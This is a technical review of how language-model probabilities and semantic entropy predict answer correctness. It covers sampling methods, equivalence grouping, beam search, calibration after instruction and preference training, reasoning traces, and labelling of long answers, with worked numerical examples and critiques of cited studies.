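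Training often helped on MATH500, where probability and correctness were linked. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed, and training on ordinary low-temperature responses often worked better than training on the more probable responses from power sampling. Each test had at most 250 questions, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

Talwar and colleagues trained models towards the power distribution by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. A common version subtracts a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the original model p. The best possible result is then proportional to p × exp(reward/β). If the reward is β(α − 1) × log p, this becomes

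p × p^(α − 1) = p^α

so rewarding a model for its own log-probability, with this penalty, trains it towards the power distribution. The method came much closer to that target than the existing sampling algorithms. The gains in accuracy were nevertheless noisy, and it beat low-temperature sampling only where the original model was already reasonably good at the task. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes another way to train towards the same target, in which the model learns from a teacher whose power distribution it tries to match.

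Earlier work was more encouraging. According to Talwar and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that using a model's own log-probability as a reward improved on greedy decoding across a range of benchmarks.

Zenn and Geiping conclude that self-training of this kind may need a model that is already accurate enough, because the correlation between probability and correctness across questions rises with accuracy. This correlation matters if developers keep only the most probable answers from a large pool of questions. Those answers should be right more often than average, although most will come from questions that are already easy for the model. If developers instead keep the most probable answer to every question, only a correlation among answers to the same question can help, and there was little sign of one outside mathematics.

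Training towards likely answers also raises the probability of whichever answer was already most likely, so a wrong answer that started at 0.4 can end up near 1. A threshold on sequence probability might have rejected that answer before training but would accept it afterwards.

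## Adding up probability over answers that mean the same

Sharpening favours the most probable string, which can be a wrong answer such as "Canada" when the right answer's probability is split among several wordings. A more direct remedy is to add up the unsharpened probabilities of answers that mean the same. Nobody can list every possible wording, so the sums can cover only a limited set of answers, and a program has to decide which of those are equivalent.

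*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) turns this idea into a confidence score called semantic entropy. In its example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely probability is spread, and is 0.94 for these three strings. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

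### Semantic entropy step by step

The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Most later studies use ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same.
3. Add up the probability in each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

The second step treats two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two go into different groups. The program puts the question in front of both answers, because "Paris" alone isn't a statement and can't entail anything. A classifier called DeBERTa, trained on pairs of human-written sentences, then labels each direction as entailment, contradiction or neither. To save time, the program compares each new answer with just one member of each existing group.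 The classifier matched Kuhn and colleagues' own labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that only counts samples. If six of ten answers fall in a group, that group's weight is 0.6. They needed this because GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time. The counting version worked about as well as the original.

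Counting samples also avoids a problem with weighting them by probability. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) write a group's weight as the total probability of its samples divided by the total for all samples. But more probable strings already appear more often in the sample, so if every repeat is included, a string's weight becomes proportional to the square of its probability, as in sharpening with α = 2. In the United States example, the right meaning would get 0.58 and "Canada" 0.41, although the model gives them 0.60 and 0.25. Including each distinct string only once in the totals would fix this.

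### Ten samples in three groups

Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which the grouping went wrong. Asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, Llama 2 sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. Suppose ten samples fall into these groups:

| Answer | Samples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 1998, in various wordings | 6 | 0.6 |
| 1999 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1998 | 1 | 0.1 |

The entropy is 0.90. The lone "1998" fails the two-way test, but most people would say it agrees with the first group. Moving it there gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and lowers the entropy to 0.61. A question whose samples split six to four between two rival dates has an entropy of 0.67, which is below the BSkyB question's entropy before the move and above it afterward. The grouping of one borderline answer can therefore change which of two questions looks riskier.

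Wrongly moving "1998" into the "1999" group would also lower the entropy, to 0.67. Merging any two groups makes the model look more certain, whether or not their answers mean the same thing.

Equivalence errors therefore add noise to the score itself, separately from any errors in the correctness labels. Even a fairly accurate equivalence test can add a lot of noise. Suppose ten differently worded answers all mean the same, and each comparison independently fails 7.3% of the time, the overall error rate on TriviaQA. The chance that all nine later answers are grouped with the first is 0.927⁹, or about 51%. For nearly half of such questions, the score would then show uncertainty even though all ten answers meant the same. The problem is smaller in practice because real samples often repeat the same string.

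### The weight of the answer's own group

Semantic entropy has one value per question, whichever answer the system returns. In the BSkyB example, it is 0.90 for both "1 October 1998" and "1999". The weight of the returned answer's own group is a direct estimate of the model's probability for that answer's meaning. It is 0.6 for "1 October 1998" and 0.3 for "1999", so we can use it to compare answers to the same question.

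*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* derives this quantity by applying the zero-one score to meanings instead of strings. The resulting uncertainty is one minus the total probability of the most probable group of answers with the same meaning. The paper calls the measure maximum cluster probability but leaves testing it to future work.

Neither measure can detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model repeats the same misconception in all ten samples, the entropy is zero and the group has a weight of one. Farquhar and colleagues try to detect only what they call confabulations, errors that change with the random seed. For example, when they asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

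### How much grouping adds

In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from length-normalised probabilities without grouping answers by meaning. The gain is large, but the comparison did not include the probability of a single greedy answer.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* did include it. These are averages over its 18 comparisons:

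| Score | Without grouping | With grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy from sequence probabilities | 0.677 | 0.690 |
| Entropy from length-normalised probabilities | 0.689 | 0.703 |
| Entropy from counts | – | 0.707 |
| Log-probability of the greedy answer | 0.721 | – |

Grouping answers by meaning raised entropy's AUROC by about 0.014, which still left it below that of the greedy answer's log-probability. Grouping helped more where wording varied more. For the three instruction-tuned models, when a judge labelled the answers, it raised the AUROC of length-normalised entropy by 0.03 to 0.05 on full sentences, but by at most 0.012 on short phrases.

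Grouped scores did better than the greedy answer in five comparisons. Three involved full sentences, and the largest gain, from 0.562 to 0.600, was for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. The other two involved short phrases from the same model, with gains of 0.01 or less.

Sampling error may be one reason grouping adds so little. Ten samples can estimate a group's probability only in steps of one tenth, while the greedy answer's probability can be computed exactly. In the paper's simulations with small artificial vocabularies, entropy estimates varied widely even with several samples, but greedy decoding usually found a string nearly as probable as the most probable one.

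### Beam search in place of sampling

When answers are short, much of the sampling effort goes to waste. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that 30% to 50% of sampled short answers to TriviaQA repeated an earlier one. They used beam search to get ten different answers b₁ to b₁₀, and weighted each by its share of their total probability:

uncertainty = Σᵢ wᵢ × (1 − s(bᵢ, y)), where wᵢ = p(bᵢ) / Σⱼ p(bⱼ)

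Here y is the greedy answer and s is a similarity between 0 and 1, taken from an entailment classifier. Fadeeva and colleagues call the score dissimilarity. If s could only be 0 or 1, the score would be one minus the weight of the group containing y. Each string occurs once, so weighting by probability doesn't count anything twice.

However, the score ignores every answer outside the beams. If the M beams have total probability m, the resulting error is (1 − m) times the difference in average dissimilarity between answers inside and outside the beams, so it is at most 1 − m. The typical error from M random samples is at most 1/(2√M). Fadeeva and colleagues show that when the sampling error is at this maximum, beams are more accurate than samples if m exceeds 1 − 1/(2√M).

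For ten answers this threshold is 0.842, and Gemma 3 4B met it on 22.7% of 2,000 TriviaQA questions.

The paper presents the threshold as sufficient in every case, but it can fail when the sampling error is below its maximum, as it often is. Suppose the beams hold 0.85 of the probability and all agree with the greedy answer, while everything outside them disagrees. The beam estimate would be off by 0.15, while an estimate from ten samples would typically be off by 0.11. A threshold of M/(M + 1), or 0.91 for ten answers, is sufficient in every case.

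Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on six question datasets, two of them multiple choice. They measured how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system refuses the most uncertain ones. On this scale, 0 is as good as refusing at random and 1 is perfect. AlignScore supplied the quality ratings. The last column multiplies the greedy answer's negative log-probability by its dissimilarity:

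| Model | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy, sampling | Dissimilarity, sampling | Dissimilarity, beams | Product, beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.505 | 0.543 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 0.344 | 0.376 | 0.379 | 0.417 | 0.426 |
| Gemma 3 4B base | 0.471 | 0.401 | 0.630 | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Gemma 3 4B instruct | 0.292 | 0.293 | 0.206 | 0.252 | 0.345 |
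| Qwen 3 8B base | 0.376 | 0.319 | 0.477 | 0.478 | 0.473 |
| Qwen 3 8B instruct | 0.289 | 0.299 | 0.327 | 0.355 | 0.347 |

Semantic entropy did about as well as sequence probability on three models, somewhat better on one and clearly worse on two. Dissimilarity with beams beat sequence probability on five of the six models, and the product did so on all six. The probability of one answer and the agreement between answers therefore seem to contain partly different information. Beams had the clearest advantage over samples when answers were short, and the advantage disappeared at about seven tokens.

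Beam search also raised semantic entropy's result for the base Gemma model from 0.401 to 0.472, the same as sequence probability's. But the two versions use different formulas. As printed, the sampling version averages the negative logarithms of the group weights, counting every group equally. One of the formulas in Kuhn and colleagues' paper does the same. A nine-to-one split then scores 1.20 and an even split 0.69, so near agreement is scored as more uncertain than a tie. The beam version weights groups by their probability, which may account for part of the improvement.

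### Entailment or factual equivalence

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue that entailment is the wrong test of whether two answers mean the same. They paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that also gives the publication date of his book. An entailment classifier gave these pairs an average score of only 0.29, because the short answer doesn't entail the extra detail. General-purpose embeddings, in contrast, rate factually different answers as similar. Replacing the key fact in a correct sentence, for example Darwin with Alfred Wallace, still left an average similarity of 0.91.

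Factual equivalence asks only whether two answers give the same fact in reply to the question. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to measure it, using ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions. Qwen2.5 32B compared every answer with the reference answer and labelled it right or wrong. For each of the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one, training made the embeddings of two right answers more similar to each other than to that of a wrong answer. The loss for each such triplet is

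max(0, similarity(right₁, wrong) − similarity(right₁, right₂) + 0.2)

The encoder takes the question as input along with each answer. After training, the average similarity was 0.80 between the short and long correct answers, and 0.45 for the pairs with a changed fact.

The evaluation used other models and datasets in 18 combinations, half of them with questions about images. A different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the greedy answers. Replacing entailment with the new encoder raised semantic entropy's average AUROC from 0.610 to 0.726. Across seven scores, the encoder improved 120 of 126 results. It also cut the time needed to compare a question's answers from over a second to about 0.03 seconds.

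The gain is convincing for these answers, but the starting point was unusually low. Semantic entropy with entailment had an AUROC of 0.577 on TriviaQA and 0.488 on WebQuestions, far below Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.790. Hoche and colleagues set no limit on answer length, so their samples probably varied a lot in detail, and the entailment test handles that kind of variation worst. Entailment-based semantic entropy also did worse than the average next-token entropy of one greedy answer, which had an AUROC of 0.640. The main comparison leaves out sequence probability, so it can't show whether better grouping would beat that measure.

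The new encoder still needs a similarity threshold for treating answers as equivalent. With the count-only score, the AUROC was 0.656 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.724 at 0.5 and 0.751 at 0.7. Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 for their main results to avoid tuning on the test data. The difference of 0.095 between the lowest and highest AUROC is nearly as large as the score's 0.112 gain from replacing entailment.

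The training labels also rest on the assumption that all right answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false for a question such as "Name a US government monopoly". And because training never paired two wrong answers, the encoder might fail to group wrong answers that agree. Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder learns equivalence, not truth, and give an example where two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France have a similarity of 0.98. A test on many repeated errors would be stronger evidence. If the encoder did fail to group matching wrong answers, the score would look better at finding errors, but for a reason other than disagreement between samples.

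### Meanings that ten samples miss

Better grouping can't reveal meanings that never appear in the sample. Missing them makes the count-only entropy too low on average. McCabe and colleagues borrowed a remedy from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If n samples fall into k groups, and f₁ of those groups contain a single sample, then

coverage C = 1 − f₁/n

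estimated number of meanings = k/C

This is the same Turing estimator that predicts errors on rare birthdays. In the BSkyB example, C is 0.9 and the estimate is 3.3 meanings. Once "1998" joins the first group, no group has only one sample and the estimate drops to 2. If all ten answers differ, C is zero and the formula fails. In that case, McCabe and colleagues use a second estimate, based on graded entailment scores. In all other cases, they take the larger of the two estimates.

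Coverage can also correct the entropy. With pᵢ for the share of samples in group i,

corrected entropy = −Σᵢ C pᵢ log(C pᵢ) / (1 − (1 − C pᵢ)ⁿ)

The factor C leaves some probability for unseen meanings, and the denominator allows for the chance that a group doesn't appear in the sample. For the BSkyB example, this formula gives 1.06 before the borderline answer changes groups and 0.62 afterwards, compared with 0.90 and 0.61 without the correction. The correction therefore makes the score more sensitive to that one grouping decision.

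McCabe and colleagues' version, which uses their combined estimate of the number of meanings, came closest to the entropy computed from 100 samples in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.68 to 0.80. But an equivalence test that too often treats answers with the same meaning as different would inflate the 100-sample entropy too, so matching it doesn't prove the estimate is accurate. For detecting wrong answers, two estimates of the number of meanings ranked above all but one of the other methods that need no token probabilities. The ranking is based on pairwise wins, so it doesn't show how large the differences were.

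### Answers that need no equivalence model

A program can group numbers and multiple-choice letters by exact match. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) had four OpenAI and Anthropic models answer each of 130 prompts five times, then computed the entropy of each set of five final answers, which they call answer instability. The majority answer was wrong in 40 of the 421 cases where all five samples agreed (9.5%), and in 61 of the other 99 (61.6%). Disagreement was a strong sign of error, but about 40% of all errors occurred when all five samples agreed.

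Arana and colleagues report that semantic entropy did no better, but their version also grouped answers by exact match, and they acknowledge that the two measures are functionally equivalent on these tasks. The result therefore doesn't show whether an equivalence model would help with freely worded answers.

The AUROC was 0.656 for multiple-choice questions, 0.680 for arithmetic problems and 0.963 for instructions with a formal constraint, such as listing three colours in a given format. For the constraint tasks, the program reduced each response to "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and computed the entropy of those labels. The same labels determined whether the majority answer was correct. The highest AUROC therefore comes from the one task where the score was computed from the results of the correctness check, which a user asking an ordinary question would not have.

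### When one model judges equivalence twice

Studies of freely worded answers have to judge twice whether answers mean the same thing. They compare sampled answers with each other to compute the score, then compare an answer with the reference to label it right or wrong. If one model makes both judgments, its mistakes can affect the score and the label together, which is another form of shared bias.

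Suppose a strict model treats a full date and its year as different answers. It judges answers to 100 questions like the BSkyB one, each with only a year as the reference answer, and every sampled answer is right. On 50 questions, the greedy answer and all the samples give just the year, so the entropy is zero and the strict model labels the greedy answer right. On the other 50, the samples mix years and full dates and the greedy answer is a full date, so the entropy is positive and the strict model labels the greedy answer wrong. The AUROC is 1, although the answering model made no errors.

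A lenient model can hide real errors. If the correct answer is 1998 and the model treats 1999 as close enough, it puts both in one group and also accepts "1999" as correct, so a wrong answer counts as a confident right one.

Using different models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Hoche and colleagues chose separate judges for training and evaluation for this reason, but both judges compared answers with reference answers under the same instructions. If both judges accept partly right answers, the encoder learns to group these with fully right ones, and the evaluation labels mark both kinds as right. In Fadeeva and colleagues' study, the entailment classifier and AlignScore are different models, but both check whether texts are consistent, so extra detail could cause errors in both.

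Fadeeva and colleagues also repeated their test on the base Gemma model with a different similarity model. Beam search still improved dissimilarity, from 0.567 to 0.598, but it lowered another of their scores from 0.560 to 0.542. With the original similarity model, it had raised that score. Swapping the similarity model is an easy way to check whether a result depends on it.

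## How later training and written reasoning change the link

If seven of ten sampled answers to a question mean the same thing, that group of answers has a weight of 0.7. Studies of semantic entropy mostly test how well such weights rank questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether the weights are calibrated, so that answers with a weight of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. They found that the weights are calibrated when base models answer directly, but that later training and written reasoning often make them miscalibrated.

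### Calibration over meanings

The definition uses a function B that sorts all possible answers to a question into groups with the same meaning. The probability of meaning k is the total sequence probability of its group:

π(k) = Σ p(z | prompt), summed over all answers z with B(z) = k

The model's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Lamb and colleagues estimate this quantity from samples. The model's prediction is the meaning with that probability, and it counts as right if the reference answer falls in the same group. The model is calibrated over meanings if, for every value c, a share c of the predictions with confidence c are right. This definition applies to the model's most common answer, which may differ from the answer it gives on any one run.

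Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics). Five examples in the prompt showed the model whether to answer with a short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, reasoning followed by an answer. A program compared the extracted mathematical answers, and Qwen3 14B grouped the others. They measured calibration error with SmoothECE, which replaces the bins of the usual measure with a smooth average. They tested over 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

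On the factual questions, Qwen3 14B both formed the groups and matched them to the reference answers, so the two steps could share a bias. This risk is smaller in mathematics.

### Why next-token training should produce it

Suppose a base model has a confidence of 0.7 on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every answer in the top group by 0.64, then rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to 1, lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the average cross-entropy loss by 0.023. A simple correction could therefore reduce a miscalibrated model's loss.

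In general, suppose the model has confidence c on a set of questions and is right on a share a of them. Multiplying the top group's probabilities by e^τ and rescaling changes the loss by

log(1 − c + c × e^τ) − a × τ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a. The expression is convex, so some value of τ gives a lower loss than τ = 0 if and only if c and a differ. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this equivalence for any way of grouping answers, including groupings unrelated to meaning.

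The next step is to assume that base training leaves no reduction in loss that the model could easily learn. This assumption is plausible because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible one, and earlier theorems support a weaker version of it.

A model writes one token at a time, so it can't directly rescale the probabilities of complete answers. Nakkiran and colleagues show that it would have to change each next-token probability in proportion to

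old probability × (1 + (e^τ − 1) × g)

where g is the chance that the answer will end up in the top group if this token comes next. Take e^τ = 0.64 and a question whose top group is "Paris". The first token "Paris" has g = 1, so its probability is multiplied by 0.64. "Rome" has g = 0 and keeps its old value before rescaling. If 70% of answers starting with "The" go on to name Paris, the factor for "The" is 0.75. To make the correction, the model needs an estimate of g, and of its overall confidence, before it has written anything. It has to predict its own answer, which is easier than knowing the right one.

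Three predictions follow:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated, because they can usually predict what they will say.
- Training with objectives other than cross-entropy can break calibration, because the argument about the loss no longer applies.
- Reasoning before the answer can break it even in a base model, because the model can't foresee where the reasoning will lead.

The theory also applies only to questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues exclude TruthfulQA for this reason, so the poor results on its questions about misconceptions don't contradict the theory.

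### Base models that answer directly

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. A weak model can be calibrated because its answers to hard questions vary, so the most common one gets a low probability. For full-sentence answers, the examples in the prompt deliberately varied the phrasing. The probability of any one sentence depends heavily on how it is phrased, but the total probability of all sentences with the same meaning was still a good estimate of the chance of being right.

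To test the proposed mechanism, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K. Each add-on had to predict the model's likely final answers immediately, without the sentence or reasoning around them. The gap between its predictions and the model's real distribution of answers shows how hard that distribution is to predict. Across the 15 combinations of model and answer style, larger gaps tended to go with larger calibration errors. Most of the high values came from reasoning, so something else about reasoning could explain the pattern. The smallest model answering in sentences is a more useful case because it didn't reason, yet its answers were hard to predict and it was poorly calibrated, as the theory implies.

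### Instruction and preference training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early, well-known example of calibration getting worse after base training. On part of MMLU, the base model's probability for each of the letters A to D closely matched how often that letter was right, but the match was much worse after post-training. A letter is a single token, so differences in wording can't explain this. A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain it either, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports the same change on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B, whose post-trained versions are significantly overconfident.

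"Post-training" covers several procedures, and Nakkiran and colleagues separated two of them by comparing three models from one lineage:

| Model | Last stage of training | Calibration over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Next-token prediction on general text | Good |
| Zephyr 7B SFT | Next-token prediction on example responses | Better than after preference training |
| Zephyr 7B DPO | Preferences between pairs of responses | Significantly worse |

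The middle stage, supervised fine-tuning, still minimises cross-entropy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one, an objective that does not train probabilities to match frequencies. The comparison fits the theory well, but the last stage changed the training data as well as the objective, and the comparison covers only one model lineage.

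In the paper's later abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues write that "instruction-tuning procedures" break calibration, whereas in the 2025 version they attributed the problem to reinforcement learning. The later wording is too broad, because the supervised Zephyr model learned to follow instructions and stayed better calibrated than the DPO model.

*CATTO* (2026) avoids at least some of the damage from preference training by adding a calibration objective. On multiple-choice questions like those in its training data, it reports a calibration error 2.2% to 7.6% lower than with plain DPO, with no loss of accuracy.

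### Three probabilities for one answer

When a model reasons before answering, "the probability of its answer" can mean three different things. Write r for the reasoning trace and a for the final answer:

- The whole output has probability p(r | prompt) × p(a | prompt, r).
- The answer given the trace has probability p(a | prompt, r).
- The answer summed over traces has probability Σ p(r | prompt) × p(a | prompt, r), with the sum taken over every trace the model could write.

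Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and could write any of 100 reasoning traces, each with a probability of 0.01. Sixty are correct and lead to 408. The other forty contain the error "17 × 4 = 58" and lead to 398. The model then copies the trace's result as its final answer with a probability of 0.99, whether the result is right or wrong.

| Probability | Right answer, 408 | Wrong answer, 398 |
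|---|---|---|
| Whole output | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Answer given the trace | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Answer summed over traces | about 0.59 | about 0.40 |

Given its trace, the answer is nearly certain in both cases, because 398 follows from a trace that contains the slip. This probability measures whether the answer fits the reasoning, so it can be used to detect a trace that reached no clear conclusion but not one that reached a wrong conclusion. The probability of the whole output depends on the trace's wording as well as its result, and real traces vary far more than these. In this example, only the sum over traces favours the right answer, but estimating it takes many samples.

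*CALIBER* (2026) makes a related distinction for confidence that a model states in words. Before reasoning, the stated confidence should estimate the model's chance of solving the problem, which is about 0.59 here. After reasoning, it should estimate the chance that this answer is right, given the trace. A good estimate would be close to 1 after a sound trace and close to 0 after the slip. None of the three probabilities in the table follows this pattern.

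### Calibration with and without reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues' test estimates the answer summed over traces. These are their calibration errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2. The two figures for direct answers are for short phrases and full sentences, with the smaller one first:

| Size | Base, direct | Base, reasoning | Post-trained, direct | Post-trained, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
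| 4B | 0.017, 0.018 | 0.230 | 0.490, 0.941 | 0.099 |
| 8B | 0.017, 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.507, 0.947 | 0.126 |
| 14B | 0.024, 0.030 | 0.202 | 0.504, 0.951 | 0.154 |

Reasoning made the base models' calibration errors roughly ten times larger, as the theory predicts, but made the post-trained models' errors much smaller. Reasoning therefore harms calibration only in models that were calibrated to begin with. The calibration errors above 0.9 are suspiciously large. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed the share of its predictions that are wrong, so at least 94% of the predictions behind each of those errors must have been wrong. Answers in an unexpected format may account for some of these.

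When the base models used reasoning, they were underconfident, which is unusual. Suppose 60% of a model's traces reach the right answer on every problem, and the rest scatter over different wrong answers. The most common answer is then always right, but its weight is only 0.6, which gives a calibration error of 0.4. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K. The 0.6 is too low only as a confidence in the majority answer, since it is exactly the chance that a single run is right. Taking a majority vote instead of a single run therefore raises accuracy by the same 0.4.

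Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2.

### Rewards for right answers

Developers now commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a popular version called GRPO, the model writes several responses to a problem and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then raises the probability of responses that scored above the group's average.

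Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart, and answer A is right for 60 of them and B for 40. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probability of A, the average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. This training therefore pushes the model to always answer A with complete confidence, although A is right only 60% of the time. If A is right for 90 of another 100 questions, training pushes p to 1 there as well. At that limit, the probabilities are no longer calibrated, and they can't rank the two kinds of question because both have the same score. The AUROC for answer A falls from 0.70 to 0.50.

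Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B with its long reasoning mode off, and tested it on the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. That increase is modest for so few problems, but the rise in average confidence is large.

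It is less clear how the paper measured that confidence. It defines token-based confidence as the plain product of the token probabilities, but for a 1,000-token solution, a product of 0.88 would need an average token probability of about 0.9999. The 0.88 is therefore more likely to be length-normalised or stated by the model. If it is length-normalised, the log-probability of a 1,000-token solution rose from about −128 to −20.

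Ma and colleagues also argue that a reward for correctness alone is highest only when the model puts all its probability on a single right response. Their proof doesn't establish this, because a model that gives a thousand right responses a probability of 0.001 each earns the same reward.

Several groups have added calibration to the reward:

- *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence after reasoning and penalises the squared difference between that number and the result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It reports much better calibration than ordinary reinforcement learning, with strong accuracy.
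- *C²GSPG* (2025) trains the length-normalised probability of the whole response to match its correctness.
- *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards agreement among right samples and disagreement among wrong ones. It reports that confidence based on semantic entropy improves in both calibration and AUROC.

On the AIME problems, Ma and colleagues found that the methods of *Beyond Binary Rewards* and *C²GSPG* gave better calibration but lower accuracy than GRPO. They attribute this to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. If an overconfident model's more confident responses to a problem are right more often, then training towards right responses also raises confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. The size of the conflict depends on the covariance between confidence and correctness among responses to the same prompt. Zenn and Geiping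 found that the corresponding correlation for sequence probability averaged about zero outside competition mathematics, so penalizing sequence probability might conflict less with accuracy on other tasks.

Ma and colleagues' method rewards the model separately for its reasoning and for the confidence it states afterward. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the method cut Qwen3 8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched GRPO's accuracy. Users therefore get a more reliable stated confidence, but these results don't show whether the sequence probability became more informative.

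### Better ranking with worse calibration

Zenn and Geiping found that more probable answers were more consistently right in post-trained models than in base models. They call this surprising, because researchers usually consider base models better calibrated. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things.

Zenn and Geiping measured ranking, which can stay good while calibration gets worse. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) reported that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions were miscalibrated but still predicted correctness.

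Another difference is that Zenn and Geiping score a single string, while Nakkiran and colleagues add up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning. A base model's probabilities for meanings could therefore be perfectly calibrated even if a right answer with many wordings has a lower string score than a doubtful answer with only one. Post-training may make a model's wording more uniform, which would bring the ranking of strings closer to the ranking of meanings, but neither study tests this.

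Written reasoning is another difference, since many of the responses in Zenn and Geiping's study contain it. Nakkiran and colleagues' base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but they too were poorly calibrated when they wrote out reasoning first.

Some of the difference between base and post-trained models remains unexplained. In Zenn and Geiping's data, the difference comes mostly from IFEval, which has no factual answers. The correlation also rose with accuracy, so post-trained models may rank answers better because they are more accurate. But in the earlier comparison of Llama 3.1 models answering short factual questions in full sentences, plain log-probability had a lower AUROC after instruction tuning at both model sizes. The reward argument predicts this loss of ranking but can't explain why ranking improved elsewhere. To find out why, researchers could sample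 answers to the same questions from a base model and its post-trained version, with and without reasoning, and compute both the string probabilities and the group weights for those answers.

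## Long answers, and tasks where correctness can be checked exactly

A short factual answer usually makes one claim, so a single label of right or wrong can describe it, but a longer text makes many claims. Suppose a model writes that Charles Darwin was born in Shrewsbury in 1809, studied at Cambridge and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1869. Only the last date is wrong (it should be 1859). A single label for the whole text would either hide that error or reject several true statements.

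Long answers are hard to label reliably. Labeling is much easier when a program can check the result, for example by running code against tests. Researchers can use such tasks to measure how well sequence probability predicts correctness when few labels are wrong, although the tasks differ from factual questions in other ways.

### One score and one label for a whole text

If one wrong claim makes a whole text wrong, long texts will rarely be right. For example, if each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, a text with ten claims has about a 60% chance of being entirely right, and a text with fifty has about an 8% chance.

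A single score for the whole answer is no better, because sequence probability shrinks with every token and length normalisation dilutes an isolated error even more than it does in a sentence. If one token is a wild guess with a probability of 0.05 and the other 299 each have a probability of 0.99, the length-normalised probability is still 0.980.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested sequence probability on both kinds of text. The short answers came from SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA. The long texts were answers to biomedical research questions and summaries of news articles. The scale is the one from the beam-search study, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect:

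| Model | Short answers | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.64 | −0.10 |

Sequence probability predicted correctness on short answers at least as well as nearly every probe trained on other datasets, but it was useless on long texts, at least by this experiment's labels.

### How good the labels are for long texts

Those labels were quality ratings from AlignScore, the model that checks whether two texts are consistent. One of the researchers compared several labelling methods with their own preferences between pairs of outputs, using 50 pairs per dataset. The measure, Somers' D, is the share of pairs on which the method agrees with the human minus the share on which it disagrees:

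| Labelling method | SciQ | TriviaQA | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| AlignScore | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

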